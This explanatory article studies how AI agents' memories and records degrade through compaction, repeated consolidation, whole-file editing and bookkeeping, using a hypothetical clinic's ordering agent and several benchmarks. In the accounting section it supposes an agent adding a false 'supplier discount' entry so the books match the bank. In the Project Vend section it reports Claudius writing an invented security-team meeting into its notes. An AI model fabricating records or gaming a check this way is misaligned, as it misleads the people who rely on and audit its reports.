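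Pinning works much better. The rule stays in a separate list that the model never summarises, and the harness adds the list to the context after every compaction. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads each user message as it arrives and copies any constraint to the list. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant option, where guessing gives 50%, the agent's score rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading a history of 100,000 tokens this way took at most 13 seconds.

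The small model reads only what users write, so it would miss a prepayment condition in a supplier's email. It also adds constraints without removing any, so when the €500 limit becomes €800, the agent will have both limits unless the clinic has some way to remove the old one.

A clinic that knows its rules in advance can write them into the system prompt instead of relying on a model to find them. In Claude Code, they go in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. Anthropic warns that rules in subfolders, and rules that apply only to certain files, become part of the history when they load, so compaction summarises them with everything else. A clinic could easily lose a rule about orders this way by putting it in the "orders" folder, where it seems to belong.

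Saving the full history to disk preserves the manager's exact words for the auditor but helps the agent much less. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the saved file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. An agent can look up a price when it notices that one is missing, but it won't notice a missing sign-off rule, because the summary looks complete without it.

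KVMEM, a system by Chai and colleagues, avoids this by choosing the old passages itself. When a model processes text, it computes a set of numbers for each token, known as the KV cache. KVMEM stores these numbers instead of discarding them, and before each step it brings back the blocks that seem most relevant. On a set of long programming tasks, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 48.4% with KVMEM and 43.8% with compaction alone. The gain is fairly small, and the system can still pick the wrong blocks. A clinic would also have to run the model on its own hardware.

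A further remedy is to check the summary against its source, which catches a different kind of error. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts and found that 21 ask the model for decisions or next steps as well as for what happened. The model then writes plans into the summary, and the agent later reads them as established facts. Min and Chen sorted 26,881 entries from OpenClaw summaries by whether an earlier summary or a tool output supported them:

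| Part of the summary | Entries without support |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

(These are upper limits, because the judge model was strict and rejected many supported entries.)

Many of the unsupported entries were harmless, but some led to failures. Of 35 failed runs, 29 failed because the agent followed an instruction in the summary. In one, a user had asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary said only to send the list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In the same way, a summary could turn the manager's "I may reorder gloves in March" into "Next step: order gloves".

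Min and Chen's remedy is to have a second model score how well each entry in the summary is supported, and to delete the entries that fail. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three of its attempts rose by 2 to 9 percentage points, for example from 64.3% to 73.2%. But when the model that wrote the summary also judged it, in three of four settings the results were worse than with no check.

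This check can only delete entries, so it can't restore a missing €500 rule, and it could delete the rule if it had survived. In Min and Chen's tests, the user gave a single instruction that stayed in view throughout, so the judge didn't count it as a source. The manager's rule came in a chat message that the compaction has since removed. Unless the clinic sets the judge to accept her messages as sources, it may delete the entry "orders above €500 need sign-off" as unsupported. Min and Chen note that conversations with several user messages would need this change, which they haven't tested.

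For this rule the clinic should use both pinning and the block in the harness described at the start. Pinning lets the agent plan around the rule, for instance by asking for the signature on Monday so that the order can go out on Tuesday. The block stops any order above €500 from going out without a signature. If a bad summary has dropped the rule and the agent tries to send order 1187, the tool returns an error such as "orders above €500 need the manager's sign-off", which puts the rule back in the context.

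The block has to read the total and the signature from the database, not from the agent's summary, where "needs sign-off" may have become "signed off". It should also add up recent orders to the same supplier. Otherwise, an agent that gets the error message but has lost the conversation where the manager explained the rule may find that two orders of 20 boxes at €287.00 each go through.

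## Repeated rewriting of stored memories

Compaction shortens an agent's working history. Many systems also have a model rewrite the memory store itself, merging overlapping entries and rewording the rest. This is called consolidation, and examples include ChatGPT's background process and Mem0's "dream" step. Each pass rewrites the output of the last one, so the meaning gradually changes, which is known as paraphrase drift.

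Suppose the clinic's agent writes this note in March: "Order 1187 came two days late because the supplier's warehouse was moving. The manager may try another supplier if it happens again." In April the agent tidies its notes and shortens this one to "Glove deliveries can be late, and the manager plans to try another supplier." In May it merges this note with one about a late syringe delivery from a different company. The merged note reads "Suppliers deliver late. The clinic is changing suppliers."

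The last version leaves out the reason for the delay and the "if", presents a possibility as a fact, and treats two companies as one. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might have approved every change.

### Passing a text down a chain of models

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied drift by having models translate short texts from English into another language and back 100 times. One news story, translated through Thai, was originally about a driver who was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the bus in the story had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

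The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but its currency changed, and it went from being the value of a car to a fine and then a payment. A program that only checks whether "574.00" still appears in the clinic's notes would miss this kind of error.

The speed of the drift depended on the translation route. One model lost facts less than a quarter as fast with French as with Thai. When the chain ran through four languages and switched between two models at random, only about 5% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original after ten rounds. Drift also occurred without translation. In a smaller test, models rephrased English articles under instructions to preserve the full meaning, and factual accuracy was still falling at round 100.

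A stricter prompt slowed the drift, and so did a low temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. With the temperature close to zero, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then held steady. This is plausible because a model that always picks the most likely word gives the same output for the same input, so once a rewrite leaves a text unchanged, later rewrites will too. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so a current model would probably drift more slowly.

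Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar test with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation, marked 26 details in it, and passed it through 100 steps. At each step, the model had to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 34% of the details remained after the last step, and most of the losses came in the first 20.

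That instruction invites cuts, so the total loss is less informative than the order in which things disappeared. The name of the city always survived, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. Percentages, quotations and claims attributed to people also went early. These details help readers judge how far to trust the rest, yet people who read the final versions found those versions more credible and polished than the originals. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's serial reproduction studies, published in 1932, people who retold a story from one another's versions also made it simpler and more conventional.

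Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten versions of one text that ranged from very cautious to absolutely certain. All ten ended up at about the same moderate level of certainty.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a more one-sided shift. They had models paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports and had another model judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew. With sentences from scientific papers, almost all the change came in the first paraphrase. These figures are rough, because people agree only loosely on how certain a sentence sounds. But in both studies, cautious wording, like the "may" in "may reorder gloves", tended to get firmer.

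Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 still raised the certainty of 17.4% of the radiology sentences in a single paraphrase. Prompts helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty, the share of distorted science sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty mostly balanced overstatement with understatement, which corrects the average but leaves many individual sentences wrong.

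Setting the temperature to zero made this kind of distortion worse, although it had slowed the drift in the telephone game. The two results are compatible because the drift in the telephone game built up over many rewrites, whereas Belem and colleagues measured distortion after only one. At a low temperature, the model chooses the likeliest paraphrase more consistently, so if the likeliest paraphrase of "may" is "will", it will make that change more often.

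### Lessons that got worse with every update

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested memories that an agent relies on for its work, unlike the text in the chains above, which nobody had to use. After each task, a model turns what happened into general lessons, and it revises them as more tasks come in.

Their clearest experiment used puzzles in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program to apply it. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 chosen puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and try the same puzzles again with those lessons in its context.

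When the model consolidated all the solutions in one update, it still solved 18 or 19 of the 19 puzzles after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. It solved only 10 (52.6%) by the tenth round when it updated the memory after each puzzle. (The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54%, but the paper's own figures put it at about 47%.) The solutions were correct in both cases, so the drop came from how the model processed them.

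The gap was much narrower when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. On average, the model solved 70.0% of the puzzles with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the repeatedly updated one. The original starting score of 100% was probably inflated, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved, and it may solve some of them only occasionally.

A wider test with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a fairer picture. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of the puzzles without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. After the tenth round, it failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs, though it had solved each of them at least once without memory.

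Stronger and newer models showed the same pattern. In another test, each model ran as a coding agent with full control over its memory, so it could inspect, revise or delete anything. The scores are the share of 50 puzzles solved:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
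| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 ended up scoring lower than it did with no memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. GPT-5.5's drop of 12 points is six of the 50 puzzles, and the best of several scores is partly luck, so any later fall looks larger. But all four models' scores fell, and so did those of each of seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, in at least one setting.

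### Which part of the update does the damage

An update can do harm in several ways. The model may lose something when it first turns an example into a lesson. Its earlier lessons may influence how it reads the next example. And it may damage good entries by rewording them. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 examples one at a time and restricted what it could see or change. Then they tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types:

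| How the memory was updated | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Entries rewritten in place | 43.2% |
| Append-only, earlier entries visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, no rewriting | 64.0% |
| Append-only, earlier entries hidden | 70.0% |
| Raw episodes, no consolidation | 76.6% |

The model solved 38.6% of the puzzles with no memory. The memory it rewrote in place raised that by less than five percentage points, while the raw episodes (past puzzles with their solutions) raised it by 38.

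Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, no more than the default method typically varies between runs. Hiding the earlier entries while the model wrote new ones gained another 20, but this benefit disappeared when the model handled eight examples at a time. Hiding entries is also impractical because a model that can't see them keeps writing duplicates, and in the eight-example test the memory eventually overflowed the context window. Adding and deleting entries without rewording them is easier to use in a real system, and it did well at both batch sizes.

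In one run, GPT-5-mini saw a single puzzle, "recolour the largest object", and rewrote its memory 50 times. The first version included the phrase "max size". By the last version, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no hint that the attribute was size. The instruction was still accurate but too vague to solve the puzzle with.

In other runs, the model merged cases that it should have kept separate. It added steps from two other types of puzzle to an entry for a puzzle about objects inside a frame, and the combination was wrong for all three. When the researchers also let the model learn from failed attempts, it treated a recurring bug in its own code as a deliberate rule and wrote instructions for a type of puzzle that didn't exist.

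Most of this damage was gradual, but some was sudden. In a simulated household, the small model GPT-5-nano maintained a memory of 50 entries totalling about 48,500 characters, then merged them all into one entry of 1,960 characters in a single update. An agent that had completed 37 of 48 tasks with the old memory completed 24 with the new one. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this "context collapse" and attributes it to having a model rewrite all the accumulated text at each step.

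### From lessons to records

These results all measure how useful lessons are rather than how exact the entries are, so the clinic can't work out from the 43.2% how many of its orders would be wrong after 400 updates.

But the process that damaged the lessons would also run on the clinic's notes. A model rereads its own text without the source beside it and writes a tidier version. This damaged lessons even when the input was correct, often by removing the specific details that made an entry usable, and an order book consists almost entirely of such details. An order book also gains nothing from generalising. A lesson about grids may help with a new puzzle, but merging orders 1187 and 1178 into "glove orders of about 40 boxes" removes the details someone needs to pay an invoice.

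### Why consolidate at all

A record that keeps everything in its original form never stops growing. If each of the clinic's 5,000 orders a year comes with 500 tokens of correspondence, one year's correspondence is 2.5 million tokens, more than twice what fits in a million-token context window. Search can find the emails about one order, but no single email shows that a supplier's August deliveries tend to be late. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents will eventually need abstraction, because raw histories grow without bound and are hard to combine into anything new.

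Consolidation also helps at first. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 18 points before its memory began to decline. In a simulated online shop, a system called Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% to 64% with lessons from eight examples, but the gain had disappeared by 128 examples.

Plain logs of past tasks often did better than consolidated memories. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini completed about 52% with no memory, 75% with the best of three consolidation systems and 91% with the logs. The logs were also summaries, but the model wrote one per task and never revised it. Consolidation did better in some comparisons. On a set of app-based tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one consolidation system and at most 70% with logs.

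A long context by itself reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points. The context limit and the cost of tokens are therefore better reasons to consolidate memories than concern that a long context will make the model less accurate.

### When to consolidate, and from what

The clinic should keep exact values, verbatim texts and standing rules out of consolidation. It can still consolidate impressions and lessons, but it is most important that the model write each summary from the original emails and logs, not from its previous summary.

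Suppose the agent keeps one running note about a supplier and revises it every month. By December, it has rewritten January's events 11 times. If it instead writes a separate note for each month from that month's emails and never revises it, it has restated January's events only once. A yearly overview made from the 12 notes adds one more restatement, and the clinic can have the agent check anything important against the emails.

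This only works if the originals survive. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which consolidation may change the agent's own notes but never the recorded history underneath.

Where a running note is unavoidable, the agent should rebuild it from the source at regular intervals. Lam and colleagues show why with a simple bound. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, then T rewrites can add up to

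T × ε

If the system instead corrects the memory against an unchangeable log every N rewrites, no more than about

N × ε

can build up, plus whatever error the correction itself leaves behind. For a note that the agent rewrites weekly for three years, that means 156 steps of possible drift without rebuilding and four with a rebuild every four weeks. The bound comes from a conceptual paper with no measurements, and it assumes that the correction works. A model that rebuilds a note can still misread an email. The next rebuild starts from the email again, so the mistake isn't passed on, but it can't take back an order that the agent placed in the meantime.

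Consolidating less often helps too. In the puzzle tests, GPT-5.4 solved 59.0% of the new puzzles when it consolidated 32 examples at a time, compared with 43.2% when it consolidated after every example. Zhang and colleagues also found that memories were better when each update covered a single type of task. The clinic could wait until the notes on one supplier are too long to use and then consolidate only those. A nightly run over the whole store would consolidate too often and mix different types of task in one update.

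Sometimes it is enough to archive old notes and leave the wording of the others as it was.

Some lessons don't require a model. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026), which describes a memory for robots, limits consolidation to what code can calculate from structured records, such as counts, success rates and the most common reasons for failure. For the clinic, a query could compare promised and actual delivery dates and return "7 of 9 deliveries in August were late". The agent can run the query again in September, and the answer won't have drifted. The method can't capture why the deliveries were late, so a note about the warehouse move still has to come from the supplier's email.

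Finally, the harness should save the old version before it accepts a new one, and compare the two. Even a crude rule, such as rejecting any update that removes more than half of the text, would have prevented the collapse from 50 entries to one. But that rule would not block a change from "may" to "will", which adds only one character.

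## Editing files and keeping accounts

Orders kept out of consolidation are still at risk if the agent edits the order book. Suppose the clinic keeps its orders in one text file, and the manager asks the agent to cut order 1187 from 40 boxes to 30. The agent can do this by reading the file and rewriting all of it with one number changed. The model then regenerates every other order, even though those orders should stay the same.

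*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage accumulates when models edit documents many times. Microsoft Research published its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. The benchmark has 310 real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. The documents are about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and most have five to ten editing tasks.

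### Making an edit and undoing it

Researchers normally grade an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but writing one for each of 2,125 tasks would take a great deal of work. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One of their accounting documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into one file for each category of expense. A fresh session then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If both steps are perfect, the result is the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. Other tasks for the same ledger include converting the amounts to euros and rewriting the entries in the format of Beancount, an accounting program.

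The main test chained ten such pairs, for a total of 20 edits, and each edit started from the previous one's output. No session had memory of the earlier ones. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it didn't need. For the ledger, these included the chart of accounts and the expense reimbursement policy.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes splits a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, while changing it to "800 g" lowers it a lot. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge. On the harder cases, its verdicts explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores, which is a reason for caution about the many memory benchmarks that rely on a model as judge.

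This method can't show which of the two edits caused an error. It would also give full marks to a model that ignored both instructions, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 check a sample of about 12,400 edits. The models had attempted the task in about 94% of them, but only partly in one edit in six, so the scores may be slightly too high.

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average by the end. The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies the earlier constant-rate formula, (1 − p)^n, to the loss in the first pair.

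| Model | After 1 pair | After 5 pairs | After 10 pairs | Predicted for 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

### Why the formula predicts too much damage

For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts that 55% of the content (0.942^10) would survive, but 73% did. The other 18 models also did better than predicted. Opus lost 5.8% of the content in the first pair and only 1.6% of what remained in the last, so its error rate was far from constant.

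Repetition explains part of this. Most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks came up twice, and a repeated edit does much less harm than a new one. In a separate test on one document per field, GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 66.9 when the tasks varied and 87.1 when it did and undid the same edit ten times. If the score had fallen at a constant rate, the repeated edit would have left it at 54. The errors are clearly not independent, and a model that makes an edit without error once will probably do so again.

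The damage is also very uneven. About half of the Opus runs never lost ten points or more in a single pair, so its average of 73 combines documents that stayed nearly intact with others that were badly damaged. The average falls more slowly once the fragile documents have broken. The earlier product codes example showed the same pattern, since all the risk was in the same few values.

A good early score also doesn't reliably predict a good final one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one pair, but they finished 16 points apart. If the clinic tries out an agent for a month on the same kind of edit every day, it will learn little about how the agent will perform when the bookkeeper first asks for the orders by supplier. The losses slow down but don't stop. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 pairs, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7.

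### Sudden losses and plausible errors

Most of the damage came from sudden large losses, although the smooth average makes it look gradual. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by ten points or more accounted for about 80% of GPT-5.4's losses, and for an even larger share in the other models. Better models had fewer of these large losses and had them later. By the end, 38% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one, compared with 81% of those with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

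In one respect this is good news, because a program can notice when a tenth of a file changes at once. But the kind of damage also shifts as models improve. Laban and colleagues counted the elements of each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after. In the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, missing elements made up 70% to 73% of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, they made up only 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. (When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the difference between models was smaller, with deletion at 28% to 43%.)

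This makes a better model's mistakes harder for the clinic to find. Anyone who counts the orders will notice if the agent returns only 480 out of 500, but counting won't reveal the problem if it returns all 500 with three wrong prices.

Scores fell further on longer files. In tests of GPT-5.4 on documents from five fields, one of them accounting, the score after ten pairs was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of 10,000 tokens. The gap after the first pair was only about seven points. A year of the clinic's orders would be much longer than 10,000 tokens.

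Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after one pair and 6.3 points higher after ten. A clinic that edits text files should therefore keep each one short, perhaps by using a separate file for each week, and give the agent only the file it has to change.

### Was the test fair?

The most disputed result is that models did worse with tools than without them. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness with commands to read a file, write a whole file, delete a file and run Python code. All four scored lower with the harness, by six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

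In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and then writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a single passage without changing the rest of the file. Willison was confident that an experienced engineer could get better results by improving the harness. Another commenter argued that a person who had to retype a whole document for every edit would damage it even more.

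The objection is sound for an edit like changing 40 boxes to 30. DELEGATE-52 doesn't test such edits, because its designers wanted tasks that require changes throughout a document. When an edit touches every entry, a command that replaces one passage helps much less. The models could also write programs instead of retyping. GPT-5.4 used only code for 45% of its edits, but it still scored lower than it did without tools. Laban and colleagues suggest that the extra text from many tool calls made the work harder. They also say the benchmark has no tasks that a short program could trivially complete. That is a little surprising for the Hack Club ledger, since entries in such files normally name an expense account, which a script could sort by.

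Microsoft responded to the debate in May 2026 with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The post describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and warns against treating the simple harness it uses as representative of production systems. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and says production systems can reduce such losses with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the post gives no figures for how much these help, so a builder would have to measure it.

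Python files were the main exception. Their average loss was below 1%, according to Microsoft, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the researchers' 98% threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models tend to do better on repetitive and numerical text than on prose, but a strict format doesn't guarantee that they will edit a file well. In single pairs of edits with GPT-5.2, structured records, the group that includes ledgers, averaged 91.5%, below both code and configuration files (95.6%) and creative and media files (94.4%). A clinic therefore can't assume that its order file will survive editing as well as a Python program would.

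Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for newer models, or for a harness with proper editing commands. Newer models would probably score higher, since the score rose from 14.7 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 with the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. But nobody knows how much of the remaining loss better models and tools have removed.

### Closing the books every month

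An order file can also be wrong because the agent chose the wrong thing to enter, even if it copied every character correctly. In 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested this with AccountingBench. They gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and had them close the books for each month. To close a month, a bookkeeper records everything that belongs to it and checks the accounts against outside evidence such as bank statements. Penrose judged the models' results against a certified accountant's.

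After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. Errors then built up. The accounting firm GMA CPA calls the later results incoherent and reports that some models couldn't close even one month. The models had trouble with entries that affect several months, such as customers' advance payments and equipment's gradual loss of value. They tended instead to record money only when it moved.

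Errors build up because each month starts from the balances of the month before. Suppose the clinic pays €1,200 in January for a year of equipment servicing. The bookkeeper should record €100 of cost each month. If the agent records the full €1,200 in January, that month's costs are €1,100 too high and each of the next 11 months is €100 too low. An agent that looks only at February sees no servicing cost and no payment to suggest that one is missing.

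A check that the accounts balance doesn't necessarily stop this, because an agent can make them balance in the wrong way. Suppose the books show €574.00 for order 1187, but the bank shows a payment of €430.50 because the manager cut the order by ten boxes. The agent should find that out, but it could instead add an entry called "supplier discount, €143.50" to make the books match the bank. The entry would be false, and people would be less likely to look for it because the check had passed.

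*FinBalance* (2026) scores a model's journal entries separately from the totals it reports. One score compares the model's own balance sheet with the correct one. For another, fixed code applies the model's journal entries to the opening balances and computes the balance sheet. A model that reports a correct total that its entries don't produce would do well only on the first score. For the clinic, this is another reason to let code compute the totals.

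AccountingBench is from 2025, and models have improved since. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks written by experts in accounting and bookkeeping, including posting transactions and reconciling accounts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. But an agent that does a task correctly once may well fail when it repeats it. When models tried each task eight times, none got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts, although one got 21.5% right at least once.

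Raising the budget improved scores overall, but within a fixed budget, models also scored lower on tasks where they used more tokens, probably because harder tasks take more tokens. A clinic could therefore have someone review any entry that takes the agent unusually long.

Models now rarely get the digits themselves wrong. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) had models write complete journal entries from records of cryptocurrency transactions. In the best of three attempts, the quantities were right 100% of the time and the amounts 97.8%. But the best model produced a fully correct entry in at least one of three attempts for only 56.8% of the tasks. Most of the remaining errors were lines that the model left out or booked to the wrong account. Omission, the most common error in written memories, is therefore also a problem in bookkeeping, and checking the digits won't reveal it.

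Better tools may help with accounting, as they do with editing. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) had Claude balance the books of his own business in an experiment modelled on Penrose's. He argues that models could already do such work and that most industries lacked suitable tools and environments for them. As he acknowledges, his data were significantly easier to work with than Penrose's, so his experience doesn't establish how the newer models would do on the original test.

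### Agents that run a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests these record-keeping skills over a longer time by having an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Many of the agent's failures started with a mistake about the state of the business, typically a belief that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then pursued irrelevant problems or gave up. This happened with both strong and weak models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable at the time, sometimes failed badly.

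The agents usually got stuck long after their context windows had filled up, so a full window didn't seem to be the cause. A larger window therefore wouldn't necessarily stop the clinic's agent from treating "ordered" as "received", but a status field that changes only when someone scans the delivery would prevent that mistake.

The current edition, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and many millions of tokens, and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. It ranks agents by how well their business does, which gives little direct evidence of how accurate their records are. An agent with a bad stock list could still rank well by selling enough drinks, but an auditor wouldn't excuse errors in the clinic's records because the clinic did well otherwise.

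Two newer simulations suggest the difficulty remains. In *AutoVend* (October 2026), five agents each ran 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, and four did worse than a simple program that reorders stock by fixed rules. *MerchantBench* compared agents with people who ran the same simulated online shop for a year, and the best agent ended with 27.3% of the people's average net assets. Among other problems, agents wrote wrong assumptions into memory and became more committed to them each time they reread them. Poor planning explains part of both results, so they are only indirect evidence about record keeping.

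Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs also tried this with a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month under the name Claudius. It kept notes on balances and expected cash flow because the full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The payment account is an exact value that rarely changes, so code could have inserted it into every message.

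A more worrying error was a false entry in Claudius's notes. Claudius had been insisting that it was a person who could deliver products while wearing a blue blazer, and then it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes afterwards described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Staff knew that no such meeting had happened, but anyone who had only the notes would have found a complete and fairly sensible explanation of Claudius's behaviour.

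The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a database of customers and orders and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time before it answered a request. The models changed at the same time as the tools, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

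Even then, models made mistakes when they wrote figures themselves. A second agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, sent Claudius a message with a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. The model may have copied the figure from an earlier message or miscalculated it. The error was only $63.55 and probably did no harm, but a spreadsheet would have avoided it.

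Claudius also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, a staff member said everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. A supplier who writes "your manager already approved this" could fool the clinic's agent in the same way, unless the agent has to find the approval in the database before acting.

Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, and someone had to remind it first. A stored rule can have no effect if nothing brings it to the agent's attention when it applies.

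### Rewriting, replacing or running a script

An agent has three main ways to change a file. It can write out the whole file again, replace only the passage that needs to change, or write a small program that makes the change.

Rewriting a whole file exposes every entry to error, including those that should stay the same. At the illustrative rate used earlier, one error per 10,000 tokens, a model would rewrite a 4,000-token file without a mistake about 67% of the time, while a 60-token edit would be free of errors 99.4% of the time. Rewriting also takes more computation as the file grows, because the model has to generate every token (*LEDGER*, 2026). It makes sense for a short draft that someone will read in full, but not for an order book.

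In a targeted edit, the model supplies the old passage and the new one, and the harness replaces one with the other, leaving the rest of the file unchanged. The main danger is changing the wrong place. "40 boxes" may appear in a dozen orders, so the old passage should include the order number, and the harness should reject the edit unless that passage appears exactly once in the file. It should also reject the edit if the file has changed since the agent read it.

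A targeted edit can still contain an error. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what would catch such errors, giving three fairly small models 30 tasks in LaTeX, a text format for scientific documents. In many runs, the test program inserted a fault into the prepared edit or changed the file before the agent saved it. The researchers checked whether the fault ended up in the saved document.

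| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Exact patch, no further checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Patch with an edit contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| The same, with a second model reviewing the contract | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Whole-file replacement saved no faults, but it completed only eight tasks, so this is weak evidence in its favor. The researchers planted the faults, so the figures don't show how often models make such errors on their own.

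Git is the standard program for tracking versions of files and merging changes from several people. It correctly handled all 36 runs in which the file had changed without conflicting with the edit. In the other 144, it completed only 17 tasks. Git can check whether two changes to the text fit together, but not whether anyone authorised them.

An edit contract supplies that missing information. Before the edit, a model turns the user's instruction into a short list: which version of the document the edit applies to, which files and how many lines may change, and which passages must survive word for word. Fixed code then compares the prepared edit with the list and blocks the edit if anything doesn't match. The agent that makes the edit can't loosen the contract afterwards. For order 1187, the contract could allow a change to that order's line in one file and require every other order to stay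 identical.

Such a contract limits where an error can occur but doesn't ensure that the new text is right. In a follow-up test by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to change a heading, but the same phrase appeared in a comment near the top of the file, and the agent changed the comment instead. The edit was small and left all the protected passages intact, so the check accepted it. If the agent writes 13 boxes instead of 30, the check would accept that too, so the harness should read the changed line back to the manager.

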